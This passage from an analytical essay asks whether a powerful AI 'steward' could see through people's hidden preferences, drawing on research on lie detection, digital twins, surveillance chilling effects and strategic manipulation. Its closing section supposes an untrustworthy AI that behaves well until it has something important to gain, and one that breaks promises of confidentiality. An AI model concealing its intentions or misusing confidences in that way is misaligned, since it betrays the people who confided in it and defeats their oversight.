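People can also gain influence by acting together. If 100 million of a billion raters think a response deserves a 3 and all report 0, the average falls by 0.3, which could settle a close question. Rules that are strategyproof for individuals often fail against groups. Suppose two farms would each gain 10 from a canal and two others would each lose 20. If everyone is honest, the total is −20 and they don't dig. If the first two farms each report a gain of 100, the total is 160, and it would still be 60 if either farm's report were removed. Neither report alone changes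 the decision, so both farms get the canal without paying a charge.

One person can imitate a group by using several identities, a danger Conitzer and colleagues identify in internet voting. The first rater couldn't move the median by lying. But if he opened two more accounts and honestly reported 3 from each, the ratings would be 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median would fall from 6 to 3. A steward would have to be sure that each report came from a different person.

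AI assistants could make misreporting easier. Few people would study a benefits formula themselves, but an assistant could do it for everyone who asked, and many copies of the same assistant could recommend the same false answers to users who had never met. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a related weakness in auction rules that developers train with machine learning. During training, a program searches for profitable lies so that the developers can remove the incentive for them. If the search is too weak, the rule looks strategyproof until somebody searches harder, which people's assistants might do routinely.

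Delegating a lie may also make it feel less dishonest. In a 2025 study in Nature, Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 percent were honest when they could give a machine a general goal, such as making money, and let it report for them. A steward could require everyone's assistant to report truthfully, but people would then have a reason to hide things from their own assistants.

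## Whether superhuman inference could see through misreporting

A steward that received false answers from people and their assistants could check those answers against everything else it knew. Havel's greengrocer may hang up every poster, but what he reads, whom he visits and when he slips out of a meeting are each weak evidence of what he thinks.

### How weak clues add up

Suppose a steward starts by giving a 10 percent chance that the greengrocer is discontented, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then learns that he leaves meetings early, and that discontented people are 1.2 times as likely to do this as contented ones. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 raises the chance to just under 12 percent, so one such clue is almost useless. But if the steward finds twenty such clues and they are independent, it multiplies the odds by 1.2 twenty times, or by about 38, and the chance rises to about 81 percent.

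Clues are independent if, among equally contented people, those who show one are no more likely to show another. Many clues are not independent. A man who leaves meetings early, misses parades and never answers the door in the morning may simply work nights. If his twenty clues are only as informative as five independent ones, the chance is 22 percent.

Clues also rarely all point the same way. Suppose that 60 percent of discontented people show each clue and 50 percent of contented people do. A typical discontented man would then show only twelve of the twenty, and the missing eight would be evidence that he was contented. The chance that he was discontented would rise from 10 percent to just 14. With 200 such clues it would reach 86 percent, and with 400 it would pass 99. A steward could perhaps follow 400 small habits in each of a million people, which no police force can do. The steward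 could also work out which clues had a common cause, such as a night job, and avoid counting them twice.

### Private facts in ordinary writing

Language models already make inferences like these from what people write. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 comments from 520 Reddit users and asked it for facts such as each writer's home, age and income. Its first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. However, human labellers had worked out the correct answers from the comments, so the test left out anything a careful reader could not have found.

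Much simpler programs can pick up some of the same signals. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained basic classifiers on Reddit comments from people whose country, gender or personality type they knew. The classifiers often did better than a naive guess, though this depended on the comment's subject and the trait they were inferring.

The way researchers score these tests affects how impressive the results look. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports both how often a model's first guess is right and how often the answer is among its first three. A model that guesses Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain for someone in Qatar fails on the first measure and succeeds on the second. *InferPriv* (2026) sets a harder task. The model sees a single outgoing message and has to name a private fact about the writer without a list of possible answers. If the message asks for a lift,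 the model gets no credit for guessing that the writer needs transport.

According to *Beyond PII* (2025), chatbot users sometimes remove sensitive details from their messages by hand before sending them, but they find this tedious and don't do it well enough. A steward could therefore expect to learn many facts that people had not meant to disclose. But most of the Reddit users were probably not pretending to live somewhere else, whereas people who falsify their preferences are trying to mislead the reader.

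### Detecting lies

Lie detection is closer to what a steward would need. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) combined the results of 3,653 models that classified written or transcribed statements as true or false in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. On average the models were right 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If a detector this accurate judged the greengrocer's praise to be insincere, the chance that he was discontented would rise from 10 percent to about 24 percent. The detector's verdict would be useful as one clue among many but a poor basis for a decision on its own.

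Newer methods have not clearly improved on this. After adjusting for differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues estimated accuracy at about 79 percent for large language models, 80 percent for traditional statistical models, and 83 percent for smaller language models of an earlier type. These adjusted figures are all higher than the overall average, so only the differences between them are informative. Trained people scoring statements by hand also reach about 70 percent, which suggests that accuracy has an upper limit.

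The ceiling on lie detection may come from the limits of the research rather than from the lies themselves. Only 12 percent of the reports used statements the researchers could fully verify. Others relied on people's impressions of who was lying, which are often no better than chance. A steward with millions of verified examples might do better. But models tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on scored about 5 points lower than models tested on the same one, so some of what they learn about lying applies only to one kind of statement.

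Two other studies used lies that are harder to catch. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) trained models to recognize accounts with false details embedded among true ones, and the best model was right 64 percent of the time. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined people arguing for positions they did not believe, though the facts they cited could still be correct. Models that had worked well on other data fell to near chance. Language models, including larger ones, tended to judge nearly everything sincere. Political praise can be similar. A man who says the new bridge is solid may be right and still be faking his gratitude to the people who built it.

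Higher accuracy on real cases should be interpreted cautiously. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes work in which accuracy was only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends but nearly 80 percent on real trials. Researchers often infer from the court's decision which witnesses lied, so a model may partly be learning what courts find convincing.

### Simulating a particular person

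A steward might also build a model of each person (a digital twin) and question it instead of the person. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The model predicted their answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A model given only basic facts such as age and sex scored 71 percent on the same measure, so much of the accuracy came from patterns in what similar people tend to say.

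Later studies have looked more closely at whether twins capture individuals. Nearly everyone likes holidays more than dental work, so a twin that reflects only this will match a person well across a list of questions, but it can't show which of two people likes holidays more. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore compared the twins' answers with the real answers across participants, one question at a time. The answers of simpler simulated people had a correlation of 0.145 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Twins given detailed information did better, but their correlation was still modest, about as strong as the link between height and intelligence.

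*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Many models had low average error because they stayed close to a typical person's answers. If most people score near 3 on a five-point scale, a model that always guesses 3 will rarely be far wrong, but it will miss the unusual people a ruler is most likely to misjudge. GPT-4, an older model, showed the most convincing signs of capturing how individuals differ, though only for some traits.

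Even a perfect twin might not solve preference falsification. A model trained on what a person tells interviewers learns to predict what he would tell an interviewer, so a perfect twin of the frightened greengrocer would also praise the government. To find his private preference, the steward would have to ask the twin what he would say if nobody could punish him, and would need evidence of how he behaves in that situation.

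### Reading the brain

Brain recordings seem to offer information that doesn't depend on what people choose to say. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) describes a system that reconstructs sentences as people type them, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The system got 32 percent of characters wrong on average, and 19 percent for the best participants. With electrodes on the scalp instead, the error rate was 68 percent. To train the system, the researchers had to know which key each person pressed and when.

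Other tasks are narrower still. *Magnetoencephalography (MEG) Based Non-Invasive Chinese Speech Decoding* (2025) reports identifying words 2.5 to 3 times as often as chance, with smaller gains when a system was tested on people it hadn't been trained on. In the benchmark used by *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026), a system is given the exact time a person hears a word and has to rank fifty possible words. Electrodes inside the skull give clearer signals, but *The 2025 PNPL Competition* (2025) notes that surgery is dangerous and hard to extend to many people.

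These systems recover words that someone is hearing or typing, and the researchers know what those words are. Nobody in the experiments is concealing a political opinion. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues decoded the gist of stories from brain scans, but participants could defeat the decoder by naming animals in their heads or silently telling themselves a different story. Better sensors and algorithms could change this, since holding a hidden opinion presumably makes some difference in a person's brain.

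### When behaviour is identical

More intelligence and better data could therefore ease many of the limits on present systems. A steward could combine more clues, recognize a lie in an unfamiliar setting and build a twin that differed from the average person. But under complete pooling, discontented and contented people do the same things equally often. Each observation then multiplies the odds that someone is discontented by 1, so even a million observations leave those odds unchanged. The steward can still have an estimate, for example because 40 percent of shopkeepers in freer countries dislike their governments, but nothing this greengrocer does will improve it.

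Such complete pooling would be hard to keep up, because a discontented man would have to match his contented neighbours in everything the steward could see, perhaps including how long he hesitated before applauding. A more perceptive observer forces people to imitate more, and some will fail.

However, the failures reveal little about the people who conceal their views successfully. Suppose 40 of 100 shopkeepers are discontented and four of them give themselves away. Of the remaining 96, 36 are discontented, so the steward's estimate of the chance that any one of them is discontented has only fallen from 40 to 37.5 percent. It might also assume that the four are typical of the discontented shopkeepers, when they may be angrier or worse actors than the other 36.

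### Correcting an average

A steward that needs only the overall level of support, as in the railway example, has to know what share of opponents lie. Suppose 90 percent of people profess support and no real supporter claims to be opposed. The 10 percent who admit opposition are then the opponents who don't lie. If 70 percent of opponents lie, that 10 percent of the population is 30 percent of all opponents, so a third of the population is opposed and true support is 67 percent. If 80 percent lie, true support is 50 percent, and if 85 percent lie, it is 33 percent.

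Errors in the estimated rate of lying matter less where people are more open. If 60 percent of people profess support and 20 percent of opponents lie, true support is 50 percent. If 30 percent of opponents lie, it is 43 percent. This 10-point difference in the lying rate changes the answer by 7 points, compared with 17 points when the rate in the first example goes from 70 to 80 percent. The estimate therefore has to be most accurate where people are most afraid, which is also where it is hardest to obtain.

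Even a mediocre lie detector could supply this rate if the steward knew exactly how often it erred. Suppose it classifies 74.4 percent of lies and 74.4 percent of honest statements correctly, and it flags 40 percent of the professed supporters as insincere. The steward can then calculate that about 30 percent of them are lying, which puts true support at 63 percent. But if the detector is right only 64 percent of the time in this population, about 14 percent are lying and true support is 77 percent. To know which figure is right, the steward would need to test the detector on people whose sincerity it had established some other way.

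### Preferences and mistakes

Even if nobody changed their behaviour to mislead the steward, people's preferences would still be hard to infer, because people sometimes act against them when they are forgetful, impulsive or misinformed. To infer what a person wants from what he does, an observer has to know how well he pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an observer cannot determine both from behaviour alone.

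They describe a person by his preferences, R, and a planner, p, which includes all his skills and biases and turns his preferences into behaviour. The observer sees only that behaviour, p(R). Suppose a man always votes for the headman. He may like the headman and vote for him for that reason. He may instead hate the headman but have a planner that always makes him do the opposite of what would serve him. In symbols, −p turns any set of preferences into the behaviour that p would produce from their opposite, so −p(−R) = p(R). A third possibility is that he has no preferences and votes that way whatever happens.

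Without assumptions about a person's planner, the process that turns his preferences into behaviour, any preferences fit what he does. Watching him for longer does not help, because the proof assumes that the observer can already predict what he would do in every situation. Listening to what he says does not help either, since speaking is also behaviour, and his planner could make him say the opposite of what he wants. Whatever an AI does on his behalf, it cannot rule out preferences for which the harm is at least half of the worst possible.

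Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest of several rival explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the preferences and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. An explanation that merely restates the behaviour can be even shorter than a realistic one, which has to describe the man's biases in detail. The argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as one.

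Daniel Kokotajlo disputed the result in a 2019 reply, arguing that simplicity may be enough. A comparison with physics gives this some support. Physicists prefer to describe the history of the universe with short laws and a starting state because this is much more compact than listing everything that happened. Human behaviour may likewise be easier to describe with real preferences and biases than with an enormous list of responses. This is a good objection to explanations that only restate behaviour, but a weaker one to the reversed pair, which is only two minus signs longer than the sensible pair.

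Armstrong and Mindermann themselves propose adding assumptions that observation cannot supply. People often agree when they judge someone irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite work that infers a person's biases by assuming that he is close to rational, or by first studying him on tasks where researchers know what he wants. Nobody believes that hungry people secretly hate food, and a steward that accepted ordinary human assumptions would be right about most things.

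The assumptions matter more in cases people disagree about. A gambler who says he wants to stop and bets again the next day may want the money or the excitement, or he may really want to quit. A villager who stays in a valley despite a generous offer to leave may love the place or be putting off a frightening decision. A more intelligent steward would predict both people better, but it would still need someone to tell it which of their actions counted as mistakes.

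### When people adapt to the observer

The people a steward observes can also change what they do in response. Economists studying Indonesia found that after a census asked about flat-screen televisions, people reported 16 percent fewer of them in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyses such situations as a game. One player, the Jury, announces a rule for sorting people. The other, the Contestant, may then spend money or effort to change his characteristics before the Jury sees them. The Jury wants to sort people by their original characteristics.

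For example, suppose a town wants to give a grant to everyone with a true score of at least 60. The grant is worth 10, and raising one's score by a point through pretence costs 1. If the town sets the bar at 60, everyone with a true score of at least 50 can reach it for no more than the grant is worth. If it sets the bar at 70, only people with a true score of at least 60 will bother, so the town selects exactly the right people. But someone with a true score of 62 now has to spend 8 on pretence to get a grant he deserved anyway.

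The solution also assumes that pretending takes everyone the same effort. If a clever applicant needs only half the usual effort per point, he can climb from 50 to 70, while someone who needs twice the usual effort and truly has a 63 will give up. The town then rewards skill at pretence as well as merit. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come close to the best possible rule under certain assumptions about how much effort pretending takes. In general, finding the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science, even finding a rule that no small change would improve is intractable. These intractability results concern the hardest cases, so a steward might often find a good rule anyway.

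Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, reach a less obvious conclusion, which is that a decision-maker should commit to making less use of such data than seems best once it has arrived. In a simple version of their model, a steward wants to estimate how much help each household needs from the hardship it displays. Households differ in true need and, independently, in how good they are at exaggerating. The more weight the steward puts on the display, the more they exaggerate. If need and skill vary equally, the average squared error is:

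| Weight on displayed hardship | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the display) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 (takes it at face value) | 1.00 |

The best weight is 0.59. But if households expect that weight and exaggerate accordingly, the data will be fairly clean, and a weight of 0.74 would give the steward a better estimate. Households that foresee this will exaggerate more. The process settles at 0.68, where the steward has no reason to change its weight and the error is about 10 percent higher than at 0.59. To get the smaller error, the steward has to promise to leave some information unused, and people have to believe the promise. A more intelligent steward would be better at seeing what it could gain by breaking the promise, so intelligence by itself does not solve this commitment problem.

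### A test with smartphones in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested some of these ideas with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers have learned to manipulate those records. The researchers paid participants each week and built an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls and texts.

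In some weeks participants were free to behave normally. In others the app paid them for one specific behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The payments showed how easily people could change each habit. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours. Outgoing calls were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple counts were easier to change than complicated patterns, such as how much the length of calls varied. People near the top in gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those near the bottom.

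In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use led it to predict, for example, that they had a high income. Some participants faced an ordinary prediction rule and others a "strategy-robust" one, which put less weight on habits that were easy to fake. The researchers told some people exactly how the rule worked and told others only what it predicted. Disclosure reduced the ordinary rules' performance by 23 percent and the robust rules' by 9.3 percent, with margins of error of about 12 and 8 points. Earlier versions of the study gave somewhat different figures, such as 17 and 6 percent in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), but the robust rules lost less performance in each.

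Making the rules robust slightly reduced their accuracy when people did not know them. In their online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues (2026) predict that the ordinary rule for guessing income would have a typical payment error of $3.57 if people did not know the rule and $3.88 if they did. For the robust rule, the predicted errors are $3.58 and $3.59.

The experiment supports the optimistic view in one respect, since a decision-maker can plan for manipulation and publish its rule without losing much. But even when nobody had a reason to pretend, phone use explained less than 3 percent of the differences in income, partly because the participants were similar and the app had observed them only briefly. The participants also had only a few dollars at stake, and nobody was hiding an opinion. A steward would have to find habits that are hard to fake and closely related to what people want.

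### Experiments and real choices

A steward can change people's circumstances and see how they respond, rather than wait for them to reveal their views. For example, it could give a randomly chosen half of the villages in a district a stronger guarantee that nobody can trace their answers. If 75 percent profess support in those villages and 90 percent in the rest, true support is probably no more than 75 percent, assuming that supporters don't deny their support. A still stronger guarantee might lower the figure further. If professed support is no lower in the villages with the stronger guarantee, either people were honest from the start or they didn't believe the guarantee.

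Experiments can also break pooling by offering something that only one group wants. The steward might offer the greengrocer a shop in a town where nobody displays posters, at slightly lower pay. A contented man would stay, while a bitter one would gain by moving. But if the bitter man suspects a test of loyalty, he will turn the offer down, and the two will look alike again. Such an offer therefore works only if people trust the steward not to use their answers against them.

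Choices with real consequences are better evidence than opinions because people have to live with what they choose. A family that picks the worse of two schools to please the steward has to send its children there. Such choices are most informative when they affect only the person choosing and the steward does not use them for anything else. If choosing the cheaper school led to less money later, some families would pick the expensive one, which is another case of the ratchet effect. This method is even less useful for decisions such as whether to build the dam, since every household gets the same result and the steward cannot flood a valley temporarily to learn how the inhabitants would respond.

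### Signals people cannot control

The remaining possibility is to rely on signals that people can't easily fake, such as a racing pulse, widening pupils or patterns of brain activity. The Kenyan results suggest that these would be harder to game than the number of texts a person sends, but they are also harder to interpret. A man's pulse may race because he is lying, or because he is telling the truth to a machine that frightens him. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers only behaviour, so understanding in detail how a brain makes decisions could in principle add evidence that their observer lacks. Even then, the steward would have to decide which of a person's conflicting impulses to treat as his preference.

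To learn what a signal means, the steward would also need examples of people whose private preferences it already knew. It could begin with harmless subjects, such as whether people prefer tea or coffee, but a signal that works for tea may not work for a question that scares people. It could study emigrants who speak freely, much as Yang's censorship program learned from posts written abroad, but people who leave a country may differ from those who stay. After a regime fell, former subjects might explain what they had really thought. But people who lied under the old government may have new reasons to lie about it afterwards, as the reporter's failure to find Communists in Prague suggests. A system trained on their accounts could match those accounts almost perfectly and still be wrong about what they had wanted.

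## How being seen through changes what people say and want

Even if a steward could read private preferences perfectly, years of silence might already have shaped them. Kuran argues that when people hide an opinion for long enough, it can die out, because others never hear the reasons for it. People also change what they say and do once they know someone can read them, so a steward that got better at observing people might learn less from what it saw.

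### From unthinkable to unthought

People get many of their beliefs about public questions from one another. Kuran (1993), in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought*, describes two ways a view that nobody dares to express can disappear. Within a generation, people rely on "social proof", taking what others appear to believe as a sign of what is true. Between generations, children tend not to think about matters their elders treated as settled.

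Suppose some parents privately think that girls should go to school, but keep quiet to avoid ridicule. Their neighbours take the silence for agreement, and their children hear only one side. A granddaughter may then sincerely believe that school is for boys. Unlike her grandparents, she isn't falsifying a preference, and she would give the same answer in a secret ballot. A perfect mind reader would report her view correctly, even though she might think differently if her grandparents had spoken up.

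Kuran distinguishes "hard" beliefs, which rest on a person's own observation and reasoning, from "soft" ones, which rest only on social proof. A Soviet shopper could see for herself that the shelves were empty, but she had much less evidence about whether private shops would have filled them.

Communism and the Indian caste system are two of the main cases in Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviewed in The New Republic. Kuran thinks communism survived less through terror than through a "pervasive culture of mendacity". For example, the Soviet Writers' Union voted unanimously to denounce the novelist Boris Pasternak, although its members widely admired him. A young reader who heard about the vote would not have learned that they admired him.

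But people still despised communist governments after four decades of silence, or the crowds of 1989 would not have grown so fast. Their contempt may have rested on hard beliefs, since they met shortages and policemen every day. Softer beliefs may have changed more. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that, after reunification, East Germans wanted more state support for people than West Germans did. However, schooling and propaganda could have caused this as easily as silence.

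The caste system had much longer to shape people's beliefs. Members of every caste, including the lowest, shun people who break the system's rules. In principle a group could leave and found a settlement without castes, but each person waits for enough others to commit first, so nobody goes. Kuran cites evidence that Hindu ideology led many untouchables, the people at the bottom, to accept their treatment as fair.

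That evidence is hard to interpret, because people who pretend to accept their position look much like people who do accept it. The political scientist James Scott argued in 1990 that oppressed groups, including untouchables, often reject the official beliefs when their superiors can't hear them. If he is right, concealment changes private beliefs less than Kuran supposes, and a perfect mind reader would find much hidden dissent.

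Sunstein raises a different objection, that nobody has purely private preferences. A racist may have learned his views from his family, and the taboo that stops him from voicing them may be a good influence. If he is ashamed of them, what he says in public is closer to what he thinks is right. On this view, a steward that looked behind people's public statements would not always find anything more genuine.

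A steward could tell the granddaughter the arguments she had missed and then ask her again. But it would have to choose the arguments, and a very persuasive steward might get whatever answer it expected. It could instead publish what villagers privately thought, without names, and let them argue among themselves. This would help the grandparents by showing them that others agreed with them, but it would do less for the granddaughter's generation if nobody still held the other view.

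### How much visibility helps an authority

People tend to behave better when they expect others to see what they do. For example, they give more to charity and are more likely to vote. *Image versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show that this visibility can also make it harder for an authority to learn from people's behaviour. In the model, privacy means how little citizens see of one another's conduct. The authority, which may be entirely benevolent, sees only the total.

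Suppose a town asks its residents to help clean a river. Before spending its own money, it wants to know how much they value clean water. In a simplified version of the model, the average number of hours each resident works is:

2 + θ + xμ

The 2 is people's general willingness to help, θ is how much they value the river, x is how visible each person's work is, and μ is how much people care about looking good. The town chooses x and then sees the average hours. It knows neither θ nor μ, but it expects μ to be about 2, with a typical error of 1. It also has its own estimate of θ from other sources, again with a typical error of 1. If θ is really 3 and μ is really 2, the results are:

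| Visibility (x) | Average hours worked | Typical error in judging θ from the hours | Weight to give the hours rather than the other estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 20% |

Suppose a town relies on volunteers to look after its river. If nobody can see who helps, the town can judge from the total hours worked how much people value the river, but people leave much of the work to others. They work longer when everyone can see who helps, but then the town can't tell whether they love the river or fear gossip.

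Suppose seven hours would be best for the town once it counts the residents' effort. If it knew μ exactly, it would set x at 1, get those seven hours, and subtract the effect of image to find θ. If it learned μ only after choosing x, the best x would be 0.8, because visibility would sometimes make people do too much and sometimes too little. If it never learned μ, the best x would be about 0.74, because visibility would also hide what people want. The best x would fall to about 0.54 if the town could also do the cleaning itself at a quarter of the cost, since the town would then do more and a wrong estimate would matter more. A powerful authority therefore has an extra reason to leave people some privacy, though never complete privacy in this model.

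Ali and Bénabou also find that privacy should generally be greater when a society's values are changing quickly, because the authority has more to learn. Surveys don't remove the problem, since people may answer them strategically. Pooling, where people behave alike, is an exception because more visibility might lead some of them to act differently, which would make behaviour more informative.

The model is not based on data and concerns what neighbours see, so extending it to a steward that watches everyone is an inference. People who wanted the steward's good opinion would create the same confusion, and might do so even when no neighbour was looking. A superintelligent steward could avoid much of this confusion if it could work out how much people cared about looking good, because it could then subtract the effect, as the town does when it knows μ. To work that out, it would need evidence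 from behaviour that people had not adjusted to impress it.

### Reading and speaking after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. Few people had reason to think their own behaviour had attracted the agency's attention, so researchers could study how merely knowing about surveillance affects people.

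Penney's 2016 study *Chilling Effects* compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the disclosures of June 2013. He chose articles on subjects such as car bombs and the Taliban, using a list of words that the Department of Homeland Security treated as suspicious. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, average traffic to them fell by 526,614 views a month, or about 19.5 percent, in a 32-month study period. The Washington Times (2016) reports a fall of nearly 30 percent. The choice of comparison matters because traffic to the most suspicious-sounding articles had been rising before the disclosures.

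Other explanations are possible. Wikipedia may have been losing readers overall, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures. Penney also looked at 25 less provocative security articles, such as the one on the Central Intelligence Agency, and The Asian Age reports that traffic to those fell much less. A general decline of Wikipedia would not explain that difference, though fading interest in terrorism might. Strategic Study India (2016) also points out that Penney could not see which country the readers were in.

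Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014) examined Google searches in eleven countries for 282 terms that independent raters had scored for sensitivity. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. According to Priceonomics, users abroad also cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as those about gender reassignment, but Americans did not. These studies measure what people look up, and as Kuran's theory would suggest, someone who avoids reading about a subject may also end up with fewer ideas about it.

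There is less evidence about speech. In an American survey that Strategic Study India describes, 87 percent of people had heard of the surveillance and about a third of those had changed their habits, but only 13 percent said they avoided certain terms. In a 2016 experiment, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of about 250 participants of government monitoring and asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American airstrikes. Those who thought surveillance was justified were the most likely to keep quiet when they believed others disagreed with them. If this holds more widely, people who approved of a steward might still censor themselves in front of it.

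### The effects of Stasi informers on trust

East Germans had much more reason to be careful. In the 1980s the Stasi had about 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) studied the effects of this on people after the regime had gone.

The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state, so simply comparing areas with many and few informers could mislead. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders, because the Stasi's district offices set their own surveillance strategies while the central government made almost all other policy. To exclude purely local reasons for recruiting, they used only the differences in informer numbers that they could predict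 from the number of informers elsewhere in each district. They then used a long-running household survey to follow people according to where they had lived in 1989.

The average county had about 190 active informers for every 50,000 people. Adding about 70 more (one standard deviation) lowered trust in strangers, as surveyed in 2003 and 2008, by 0.098 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile. It also lowered the share who intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points and monthly income by about 84 euros.

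Before the communists took over, the neighbouring counties had not differed clearly in turnout, unemployment or support for extreme parties, which makes it more likely that the informers caused the later differences. But that check used only about a hundred observations, so it could have missed modest differences. The effect on trust is also small, although it lasted well over a decade after the Stasi lost the power to hurt anyone.

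Trust in strangers is different from honesty towards a government, so the study is only indirect evidence about a steward. It also measures the effect of spying by acquaintances, and cameras and sensors might damage trust between people less than informers did. A steward that paid neighbours to report on one another would be closer to the East German case, however kindly it used the reports.

### Getting used to being watched

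People may become less careful as surveillance grows familiar, but they can also stop thinking about a danger and still keep the habits they formed in response. Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* found that searches about the NSA jumped after the disclosures and soon dropped to roughly twice their level before the disclosures, which shows that attention faded. Yet traffic to the most sensitive Wikipedia articles kept falling for about a year, and Penney told a reporter that the decrease was "possibly even permanent", as IAPP reports.

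In a 2012 paper, Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues described a Finnish experiment in which ten households agreed to live for six months with cameras and microphones in their homes, while the researchers logged their computer and phone use. Many participants were annoyed or anxious at first. Most got used to the surveillance within a few months, partly by learning where to undress and which conversations to have elsewhere. A steward that saw people relax might wrongly conclude that they had stopped hiding things.

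Unlike these participants, who volunteered and could leave, people born under a steward could not leave and would never have known anything else. They might talk in front of the steward as freely as people now talk in front of a dog. They might also learn as children what not to say, and Kuran's theory suggests that their own children could then no longer think it.

### What a steward could give up

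A steward that wanted the truth could copy methods that people already use to protect honest speech. James Madison and the other framers of the American constitution met behind closed doors so that delegates could say what they thought without worrying about public reactions. Secret ballots do the same for voters. But Sunstein notes that people sometimes make better judgments when they have to defend them in public.

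For opinions that nobody votes on, a steward could use randomized response. Each person tosses a coin where nobody can see it, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose 1,000 people answer whether they oppose a dam, and 620 say yes. About 500 of those answers came from heads, so about 120 of the other 500 people oppose it, or 24 percent. No single "yes" proves that the person who gave it opposes the dam. But the steward gets a less precise estimate and can't find the individual opponents to ask what would change their minds. The steward also has to leave people somewhere to toss a coin unobserved.

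An anonymous ballot does little to hide a man's opinion if the steward can infer it from 400 small habits. To keep his opinion private, the steward would also have to stop recording some of those habits or delete its records of them, and it would then know less about his health and safety.

Under limits on use, the steward keeps the information but may not act on some of it. For example, it could promise that nothing a parent tells a family counsellor will reach the courts. More parents would then ask for help before they lost their tempers. But when a parent admitted to something terrible, the steward would have to either leave a child in danger or break its promise and hear less from other parents.

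Leaving powers with others has the greatest drawbacks. Independent courts could punish misuse of people's reports, and an elected council could have the right to dismiss the steward. Some regions might govern themselves, which would also give the steward a population outside its control to compare with its own. In each case, the steward would have to accept decisions that might be worse than its own, including a council's decision to dismiss a good steward.

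### Whether people would believe the limits

The limits help only if people believe in them, and some people doubt even real secrecy. The political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues reported in 2013 that a quarter of Americans did not believe their votes were secret. A steward would have to persuade people that a system far more intelligent than they are, with machines everywhere, had not found a way to look.

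Governments can also lift legal limits in an emergency. In 1942 the United States Congress suspended the confidentiality of census answers. The next year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, as Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found in 2007. People who had answered the 1940 census honestly had relied on a promise of confidentiality that a later government could withdraw.

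An all-powerful steward could always withdraw its promises, which is the commitment problem in its most extreme form. It could let people read its records about them, as Germany has done with Stasi files since 1992, but people would have to trust that the records were complete. It could publish its own design, but few people could check it, and the rest would have to trust those few. Limits would be more credible if people set them before the steward became all-powerful and kept enough independent power to enforce them. But then the steward would never become all-powerful, and people would lose any good it could do only with complete control.

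### Whether a good record would be enough

An optimist could answer that these sacrifices are unnecessary, because people learn whom to trust from experience. Few patients have read the law on medical privacy, and they tell doctors embarrassing things mostly because doctors have rarely used such information to hurt anyone. If a steward heard billions of confessions and nobody suffered for them, people would eventually stop worrying. The steward could then use everything it knew, for example to rescue the counsellor's endangered child.

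Suppose people start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the steward is untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy steward would misuse one confidence in a hundred. After 300 confidences without any misuse, that chance falls to about half a percent. People would see far more than 300 cases, so their suspicion could shrink to almost nothing within a few years.

The calculation assumes that an untrustworthy steward would sometimes reveal itself. A patient one would behave perfectly until it had something important to gain, so its record until then would look the same as a trustworthy steward's. This is pooling again, but now the steward's intentions are the hidden ones. A record of harmless use in ordinary cases is also little evidence of how even a well-meaning steward would use confidences in a famine or a revolt, when it would have much stronger reasons to act on them.

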